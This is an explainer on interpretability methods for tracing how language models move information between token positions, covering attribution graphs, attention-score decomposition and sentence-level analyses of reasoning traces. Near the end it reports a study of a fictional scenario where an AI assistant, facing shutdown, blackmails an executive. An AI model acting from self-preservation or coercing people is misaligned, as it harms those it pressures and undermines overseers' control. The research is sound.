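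Gathering does not help with state that the model has not yet combined. In the toy, no position contains the answer until the model needs it for a later token, so a monitor that read every position before then would not find it. Even at the position where the model uses the answer, it may appear late. In GPT-2, for example, there was no sign of "plasma" at the last position until the final few layers. The model also needs to gather at each position only what helps predict the next token and whatever it stores there for later ones, which may be a small part of what the cache holds. Researchers have to follow how attention heads combine features from different positions to find the rest.

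## How is a computation traced from one token position to another?

An attribution graph maps the steps a model takes to produce one output token. Its nodes are features at particular layers and positions, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs at the AI company Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. The graphs showed which earlier positions influenced an output, but not why the attention heads read from those positions. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

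### Building the graph

The neurons of an MLP are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues replaced them with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When a transcoder with 10 million features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

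To explain a particular output, researchers correct the copy for that prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add each error back as a fixed term. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

With the attention weights fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear. If a head gives an earlier position a weight of 0.6, that position's contribution to the head's output is 0.6 times a fixed matrix times its residual vector. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

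$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route between the two, through attention heads and through the residual stream. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold applies. If two sources have activations of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, their edges are 1.5 and −0.5, and the target's input is 1.

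Besides the active features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the error terms. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and lead to features that promote the right letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

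A graph describes the corrected copy, and the original model may work differently. To check, the researchers switched off features in the original and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. The same edits had similar effects in the copy and the original one layer later, but the difference grew over more layers. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

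### What frozen attention hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from features at the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". This edge correctly shows where the name came from, but it doesn't explain the interesting step of how an attention head at the second "Aunt" picked out "Sally" from all the other words.

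The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on option B but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Freezing attention causes this gap, because the graph takes each head's attention weights as given. The graph also adds the contributions of all the heads between two features into a single edge, so a researcher doesn't know which head's query and key to examine.

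### Expanding the attention score

If $r_q$ and $r_k$ are the residual vectors at the query and key positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that turn them into the query and the key, a head's score before the softmax is, up to a constant factor,

$$r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each residual vector as a weighted sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

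$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)}\, \phi_i^\top W_{QK}\, \phi_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call this query-key attribution, and they rank the terms by size to see which pairs of features produced the score.

In this example with invented numbers, two features are active at the second "Aunt" (the query position) and two at "Sally" (the key position).

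| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Activations | Match in $W_{QK}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a name is likely next | a first name | 2 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a name is likely next | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| aunt or uncle | a first name | 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The score is 3.9, and about half of it comes from the match between the two aunt-or-uncle features. If the only other position has a score of 1.0, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 95%. Without the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, the score would fall to 1.5 and the weight to 62%.

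With about a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score has about 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, so the method works only if a few terms dominate. In models with rotary position embeddings, the score also depends partly on the distance between the two tokens, which the features in the residual stream do not encode.

### Finding the head behind an edge

In a transcoder graph, an edge can connect features many layers apart. In each layer between them, the information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. With eight heads per layer, that makes nine choices per layer and about 3.5 billion routes over ten layers, not counting the different token positions a route could stop at along the way. Working out how much each head contributed would mean splitting the edge among all these routes.

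Kamath and colleagues avoid edges that contain a sequence of heads by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge. A route through heads in three different layers becomes a chain of edges with features at each step, so the graph shows what the model stored at each position along the route.

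The part of an edge that passes through attention is then

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$, and the last factor is the attention between their positions. Each term is the head's loading on the edge. Suppose that $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 3$. A head with 0.5 in the brackets and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head with 1.0 in the brackets and a weight of 0.05 has a loading of only 0.3, although it would copy the feature twice as strongly if it attended to the source. A researcher would therefore expand the first head's score.

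A graph made from residual-stream autoencoders has to approximate each MLP by its gradient on the prompt, so an edge may describe little beyond the model's behaviour on that prompt. Transcoders avoid this approximation by replacing the MLPs, which keeps the edges linear. The researchers also tried adding dictionaries for the attention layers to a transcoder graph, but errors built up from layer to layer until the error terms dominated the graph.

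### Aunt Sally, explained

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the expanded scores showed two stages. While the model processes the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for a first name match features for a title that comes before a name. These heads bring over the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. "Sally" fits both, so they copy it. Completing a pattern by copying what followed an earlier instance of it is called induction.

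In the first stage, the model carries a small piece of state between tokens. The forward pass that reads "Sally" stores keys that mark the word as the name of an aunt, and a pass several tokens later uses them. Similarly, models in Rofin and colleagues' toy task had to record at every position whether the previous token was "A".

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. In those heads, they turned down the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only when computing the attention scores, so the content available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so the feature affects which tokens the heads attend to.

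The researchers also intervened on the query side. When a French sentence asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand". When they suppressed features for "opposite" in the queries, the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

### Which answer is correct

On the multiple-choice question, a fairly small set of heads attended to the tokens of option B. Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" features on those tokens. These features matched a constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The features also matched others that mark the need for a multiple-choice answer, which strengthened this tendency. Kamath and colleagues turned the "correct answer" features down on option B, and in two further tests also turned them up on A or C. They report that these edits confirmed the mechanism.

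This leaves the question of how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for the year at the "1945" token with features for the end of the war in the question. But error terms hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the computation further.

Another prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and Haiku answers yes. With "red" in place of "yellow", it answers no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question. The graphs for the two prompts had similar features at "banana", and those features did not explain why the answers differed.

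The two cases differed in which attention heads carried the edge. The researchers found that "concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana", while "discordance heads" attended from "red" to "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and pairing red with banana did the opposite. The concordance heads then activated a feature for plausible properties, and the discordance heads activated one for statements that don't fit.

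The researchers changed the queries on the yellow prompt by adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Turning a no into a yes took a larger edit than the reverse, perhaps because several checks must all pass before the model answers yes.

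The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", features for numbers spaced five apart matched the "5" but not the "6". Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model computed the sum first.

Heads of this kind could also solve the toy problem of detecting whether two positions hold different values. An attention score depends on both positions, so one head could attend when the values match and another when they differ. The answer would exist only as a difference in attention until the heads wrote it to the residual stream, so an autoencoder reading the residual stream before then would not find it.

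### Information about Zambia stored at the word "a"

The words in these examples at least hint at why a head would attend to them, but *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they don't. HeadVis is a tool for examining one head over a wide range of text. It shows where the head attends, expands its scores and outputs into features, and ranks the heads that attend between any two tokens.

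One attention head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often attended from one place name to another, but with no obvious rule. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as all belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's queries and keys fit this pattern, since a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to the keys of other cities (+0.01).

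In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having "a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers expanded the attention score, the largest contribution came from a pair of features, one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight on "a" to 0.08, and replacing it with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10.

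The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so the researchers looked for the source of the feature. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote to the position of "a" the Zambia features that the later head's keys read. The information moved in two steps, from the nonprofit's name to an unrelated word and from there to the comparison with Ivory Coast.

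The evidence for the pattern is good, but Luger and colleagues say the pattern explains the attention only in part. When they swapped in the other 51 African countries, the median attention to "a" was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. The swaps changed the query but not the stored feature, so the evidence for the Zambia feature's role comes from the expanded score and what the earlier head wrote.

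In another of their examples, a head that performs a looser kind of induction attends from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main feature on the key side was for a newline after an "ee" sound, so the position of the line break held information about how the line had rhymed. A list of the tokens that each head attends to would show only "a" in the earlier example and a line break in this one.

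### Why one task is not enough to name a head

Labels such as "concordance head" describe what a head did on the prompts under study. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also linked the pieces of long words that the tokenizer had split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so it probably has three unrelated functions.

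Even a correct label can miss details. The expanded scores for the years suggested a simple rule covering all of 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

They also examined a head that earlier work had studied on multiple-choice questions. In the broader sample, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, but the head always copied what was stored at the position it attended to. The features that guided its attention also seemed to follow one pattern, matching content that the model had marked as relevant with a position about to use that content. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single, general function, but they are not sure because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

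### Other ways to trace attention

Several attention heads may carry a feature together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders. In these, an encoder detects each feature at a source position, a mixture of the model's heads learned for that feature carries it to other positions, and a decoder writes the result there. When the researchers allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This is moderate evidence that models spread attention features over several heads. The transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain those patterns.

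He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer with many small, sparse heads, groups of which share newly learned queries and keys. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that include these heads as nodes. According to Luger and colleagues, a weakness of both this approach and multitoken transcoders is that each learned feature can write in only one direction, so a behaviour that needs many directions, such as copying, is split across many features.

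Other methods train nothing. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe ACC++, an improved version of an earlier method called attention-causal communication. It starts from one head that attends to one token and searches for what caused the attention in four steps:

1. Split the residual vector at the query or key position into the outputs of all the earlier components.
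2. Use a singular value decomposition to split the head's matrix $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, and project each component's output onto each direction. Every combination is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the candidates from the largest down until the weight falls below a threshold, and keep the ones removed.

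ACC++ then repeats the search for the heads that wrote those signals, and continues back through the network. All the values come from one forward pass. Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with the earlier method on Gemma 2 2B, using a task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The earlier method's graphs averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges, while those from ACC++ averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges.

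In GPT-2, the graphs showed one head giving the same kind of answer from different signals, depending on the order of the names. If the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked that name as the second item of a pair, and the head attended to the mark. If the recipient came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

A language model wrote descriptions of the signals, and a second step tested whether each description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in a small Pythia model and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is lenient because it only separates meaningful signals from noise. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

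Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a feature they suspect is involved in matching queries to keys. To study categories, they gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of items followed by the name of a category, such as fruit. For each category, they averaged the products of queries with keys that matched the category, and separately averaged the products with keys that did not. The difference between the two averages is the part of the query-key match that depends on the category, and for each of five categories it was a single direction.

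They then swapped this part of the keys between an item in the requested category and one outside it. Much, but not all, of the attention moved to the wrong item, so the heads must also use other features. The method can measure that remainder, since it splits each score into the parts due to known features and a part that is left over. But it can only find features that a researcher has thought to look for.

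*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from the MLP's own neurons, uses a clustering algorithm to group neurons that play similar roles, and has language models describe the groups. Like the original attribution graphs, these hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns are computed. To measure how much a neuron's activation depends on earlier text, the researchers took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found the passages that activated each one most, and attributed the activation to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the attribution came from further back.

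They also looked in the other direction, from neurons to outputs. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time. Since they cut every text to 128 tokens, these figures cannot include influence from further away.

### Competition and compensation

A score by itself doesn't determine how much a head attends to a position, because the softmax compares it with the scores of all the other positions. In the invented example, "Sally" had a score of 3.9 and a weight of 95%. If the other position also had a score of 3.9, the weight on "Sally" would drop to 50%, although the table would stay the same.

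A head could use the competition between positions to set priorities, attending to A if A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A's keys higher scores. Luger and colleagues note that studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal such a rule, and they don't know how often heads work this way. Kamath and colleagues can expand the scores at every position, including the negative terms, but have no automatic way to find which competing position mattered. ACC++ accounts for the competition because it measures each signal's effect on the final weight.

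Switching off a single attention head and finding no change is weak evidence that the head was irrelevant. In the Aunt Sally experiment, the researchers had to edit many heads to remove the effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers start attending in its place. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to edit fewer than half as many.

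### Error terms and short prompts

Error terms matter more for tracing a computation between positions than for interpreting a single position. An error term has no incoming edges, so whatever it contains seems to originate at its own position, even if an attention head moved it there from a distant one. On one prompt with a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to the request.

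The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features. The best transcoder tested for the 18-layer model scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through at least one error term. Ordinary transcoders, which write to a single layer, scored 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a newer method that lets the number of active features vary between layers, scored 0.04 higher than a version that gave every layer the same number. That test used only 100 prompts because building the graphs takes so much computation.

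Most of the demonstrations use a sentence or two, and the computation required grows quickly with length. In a trace of 4,208 tokens, a single head with access to the whole text has almost nine million pairs of positions, and each pair expands into thousands of terms. Reasoning traces also depend on heads that attend to distant earlier tokens, and Luger and colleagues say that researchers have studied such heads less than others.

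Der and colleagues make the problem smaller by using features averaged over a whole turn as nodes. They tested whether such graphs could identify which paragraph of a long system prompt mattered for a question. For example, they measured how much more of the attribution came from the paragraph requiring step-by-step solutions when the user gave a multiplication problem than when the user made a neutral request. These graphs can cover much longer text, but they do not show at which token the model stored the information, because each feature is averaged over many tokens.

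An attribution graph explains one output on a fixed text, whatever its nodes are. It treats the tokens of a reasoning trace as given. If an earlier computation influenced the output by affecting the choice of a token, the graph shows only an edge from that token. Tracing the influence further back requires another graph for the forward pass that produced the token.

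## Which earlier sentences does a reasoning model read back?

Covering a whole reasoning trace would take thousands of attribution graphs. Bogdan and colleagues used a larger unit, the sentence. A sentence usually makes one point and often matches one reasoning step, whereas a token rarely means much alone and a paragraph may combine several steps. Their traces averaged 144 sentences, giving about 10,000 pairs of earlier and later sentences, compared with almost nine million token pairs.

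They searched for thought anchors, their name for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace. They studied a model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers, which DeepSeek made by distillation, training an open Qwen model on the output of a stronger model. The researchers tested it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and chose ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in total. They ignored the end of each trace, after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, because no sentence there could change the outcome much.

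GPT-4o labelled the sentences by function. About 33% did calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans and 14% expressed uncertainty. The last group includes backtracking, in which the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier conclusion.

### Writing the rest of the trace again

Earlier studies had often measured a step's importance by interrupting the trace and forcing the model to answer. Bogdan and colleagues also did this, 100 times after each sentence, and found that calculations changed the forced answers most. But this method can miss the importance of a plan. If the answer depends on a calculation that the model would only do 20 sentences after planning it, the forced answers will be wrong both before and after the plan.

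Resampling lets the model finish instead. To measure the importance of sentence $S_i$, the researchers:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence before $S_i$ and have the model write the rest 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, $T_i$, in place of $S_i$.
2. Keep the trace up to and including $S_i$ and again have the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A small language model turns both sentences into vectors, and the continuation counts only if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs.
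4. Compare the final answers, $A'$ without the sentence and $A$ with it.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose the model is right in 75% of continuations with the sentence and 25% of those without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The sentence's importance is then $0.25\ln\frac{1}{3} + 0.75\ln 3 \approx 0.55$.

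The third step matters because the earlier text often determines what comes next. If the model writes nearly the same sentence again, the two sets of answers will be similar even if the sentence matters a lot. The model rewrote calculations in much the same form more often than plans or expressions of doubt. However, the filter makes the estimate noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

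The researchers use the same continuations to measure how a sentence affects a later one. They compare how often the later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appears with and without the earlier sentence. In one trace, the model was working out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number a 488-page book. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through its steps again. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered by 0.22 the probability that the model would later check them.

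The method takes a lot of compute. Even though it reuses the continuations that keep one sentence as the ones that replace the next, a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, each up to thousands of tokens long.

### Finding the heads that look back

The second measure needs only the attention weights from one pass over the trace. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over all the tokens in each pair of sentences. For each sentence, they then averaged the attention it received from sentences at least four places later, which excluded attention from nearby sentences.

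Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. To rank the heads, the researchers used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. If a head gave all its attention to one sentence in 144, the kurtosis of its scores would be about 142. If it gave half the sentences twice as much attention as the other half, the kurtosis would be 1. The researchers call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads, and the sentences these heads attend to broadcasting sentences.

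Receiver heads were fairly consistent across problems. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated with its kurtosis on the other half at $r = 0.67$. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Ranking heads by kurtosis identifies where they attend, but explaining why would require expanding their attention scores into features.

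### Hiding a sentence from the rest of the trace

A head can attend to a sentence without anything later depending on it. The third measure, attention suppression, tests for dependence by preventing all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and every layer. *OBC-Prune* (2026), a method for shrinking reasoning models, reuses this test and writes the change to the attention mask as

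$$\tilde{A}[t,t'] = A[t,t']\cdot\big(1-\mathbf{1}[\,a \le t' \le b,\ t > b\,]\big).$$

The sentence occupies positions $a$ to $b$, and $A[t,t']$ is 1 if position $t$ may normally attend to position $t'$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when both conditions hold, so the mask changes to zero only where a later position would attend to the sentence. The researchers run the model on the original text with this mask. At each later token, they compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the mask and take its logarithm, then average these values over each later sentence. The method needs one extra pass over the trace for each hidden sentence.

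The three measures therefore cover different parts of what a model carries forward:

| Measure | What changes | Text after the sentence | Path measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The sentence itself | The model writes it again | Cached and sampled-token paths together |
| Receiver-head score | Nothing | Original | Direct cached links, with no test of their effect |
| Attention suppression | Later tokens' access to the sentence | Original | Cached path, including through positions in between |

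Resampling a sentence measures its total effect, including every change in wording that follows from it. Suppression keeps the text fixed, so it leaves out effects that come from changes in wording. Bogdan and colleagues describe it as isolating direct effects between sentences, but it also blocks indirect influence through the cache, much as deleting the sentence's cache entries would. No later position can read the sentence, so the positions in between can't pass on copies of its content. The model can still read anything that the later text repeats. If sentence 32 calculates a number and sentence 33 restates it, hiding sentence 32 may have little effect on sentence 50.

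### Plans and doubts matter more than calculations

When importance was measured by resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty ranked above those that recalled facts or did calculations. Measuring it with forced answers gave the opposite ranking. Calculations still matter, but a plan often determines which calculations follow. When resampling replaces one calculation, the model usually still has the plan in its context and reaches the same result through another sentence, so most of the measured importance goes to the plan.

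Receiver heads also attended most to sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and least to calculations. But the checking sentences have low importance when measured by resampling. They mostly come in the second half of a trace, when the model may already be close to settling on its answer.

The base-16 problem that Bogdan and colleagues examined in detail shows what each measure contributes. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

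Counting from zero, the trace runs as follows:

- **Sentences 2 to 11:** The model multiplies 5 by 4 and concludes that the answer is 20.
- **Sentences 12 and 13:** It wonders about leading zeros and suggests converting the number to decimal instead.
- **Sentences 14 to 33:** It does the conversion and gets 419,430.
- **Sentences 34 to 41:** This lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so the model concludes that the number has 19 binary digits.
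- **Sentences 42 to 63:** It notices the conflict with 20, repeats both calculations and gets 19 again.
- **Sentences 64 to 66:** It asks why the two answers differ and suggests that leading zeros don't count.

Resampling identified sentence 13, which suggests converting to decimal, as important. The share of continuations that ended with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply. The researchers list five replacements for sentence 13. The two that led to a correct answer both proposed converting the number, either to decimal or "step by step", while one that failed immediately wrote the first 6 as 0110. Forcing an answer at this point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

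The receiver heads concentrated on sentences that start a calculation or state a key result, which divided the trace into stages like those above. Suppression linked sentences that were far apart. Hiding sentence 12, where the model first doubted its answer, strongly affected sentence 43, which states the conflicting answer of 19, and sentence 66, which explains the conflict. Hiding sentence 32, which gives the value 419,430, affected both the decision at sentence 46 to recheck it and the confirmation at sentence 59. Bogdan and colleagues call this a tentative circuit for correcting errors. The circuit comes from one trace, and they chose the strongest links after seeing the results.

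### How closely the measures agree

The measures agree only weakly across the 20 traces. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two measures rank the same items, averaged 0.20 between suppression and resampling across pairs of sentences and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, it was 0.34. Receiver-head scores had a correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences when resampling measured that effect, and 0.19 when suppression did.

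A correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, since the measures capture different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. The correlation is reasonable evidence that the measures have something in common, but it is too weak to justify substituting one for another. The receiver-head score is attractive mainly because it takes little compute.

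A sentence's position also affects its score. As the trace grows, each token's attention is split among more sentences, so later sentences tend to score lower. Heads also attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of sentences near the end because they are close to everything that follows them. These two effects may not cancel. The researchers ignored the nearest sentences and found no sign that position had undermined their conclusions, but they did not otherwise correct for it. Adding up a sentence's suppression effects creates a similar problem, since an early sentence has more later text to influence. *OBC-Prune* therefore adjusts each sentence's score for the cumulative effects of earlier ones.

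Suppression also puts the model in a situation it never saw in training. In the base-16 trace, the model has to process the words "earlier I thought it would be 20 bits" without being able to read one of the sentences that led to them. A large change in its predictions could come from losing the information in the hidden sentence or from the unfamiliar gap in the text. The researchers' main evidence that the results are not just an effect of the gap is their correlation with resampling, but at 0.20 this evidence is limited.

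### Tests on other models

In a smaller distilled model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Bogdan and colleagues again found that planning and uncertainty sentences had the highest importance by resampling. The receiver heads favoured the same kinds of sentences, although these heads did not cluster in the later layers as they had in the Qwen model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on ways to stop others from distilling a reasoning model, used receiver heads on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation and found that many influential sentences were again plans or reflections on the model's own work.

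*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reported less favourable results for suppression. It repeated the analysis on two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and tested whether suppression could predict annotated links between each step of a trace and the earlier steps it builds on. In all four combinations of model and question set, suppression predicted the links no better than choosing the most recent steps. Suppression may still measure what the model relies on, since the annotations describe how the text fits together and the model may rely on something else. But a strong suppression score is a poor guide to the logic a reader would see in the trace.

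*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well attribution scores predict the model's behaviour. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence from the text, keeps everything else fixed and measures the change in the log probability of each later sentence. To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier sentences, taking those each method ranked highest, and measured how far the log probability of the later sentence fell.

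AttriCoT did better than suppression in nearly every combination of four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score was 3% to 19% higher across the models. On logic puzzles, the two methods were close, and suppression was slightly ahead on one model. These comparisons use suppression without a logarithm that Bogdan and colleagues specify in their paper but leave out of their code. Including the logarithm lowered suppression's score on all four models, from 161 to 99 on Qwen3-8B.

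The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it scores methods on the change in log probability after deleting text, which is what AttriCoT measures. KL divergence also differs from a change in log probability in what it captures. It covers the model's predictions for every possible token and is never negative, so it doesn't show whether hiding a sentence made the written text more or less likely. A change in log probability does show this, but it leaves out what the model might have written instead.

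Two of the lead researchers on thought anchors later qualified the resampling result. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some traces end with the assistant blackmailing him. Using the original measure of importance, the researchers found little difference between planning sentences and other kinds.

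When a sentence is replaced, models often write its idea again a few sentences later, so a single replacement understates the idea's effect. To correct for this, the researchers kept only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appeared later. Planning sentences then stood out for their effect. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), and the model usually dropped them after one to four rounds of resampling.

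Planning therefore mattered most on mathematics problems in two fairly small models. It also mattered most in a very different scenario in four larger models, but only after a change to the measure.

### Reading the reasoning while writing the answer

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined how three distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, read their reasoning traces when writing their final answers.

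For each head, the researchers added up the attention from the answer to the trace. The ten heads with the highest totals were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama model. These reasoning-focus heads overlapped little with induction heads or with retrieval heads, which fetch facts from long texts. As the model wrote its answer, a reasoning-focus head's attention often started at the beginning of the trace and moved along it in order. This path often stopped near words such as "wait", where the model had begun to check its work. Sometimes there were several parallel paths, which the researchers suggest correspond to alternative solutions or checks.

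Zhang and colleagues also used one of these heads to investigate an error. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was asked to simplify an expression and write it as $Ar^2 + Br + C$, but it lost a constant of −24 and wrote in its trace, without justification, that "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, attention from this statement went mostly to nearby words, but the reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and could be ignored. They conclude that the model confused the vanished $r^3$ term with the constant. This is plausible, but they did not change the attention to see whether the error would disappear.

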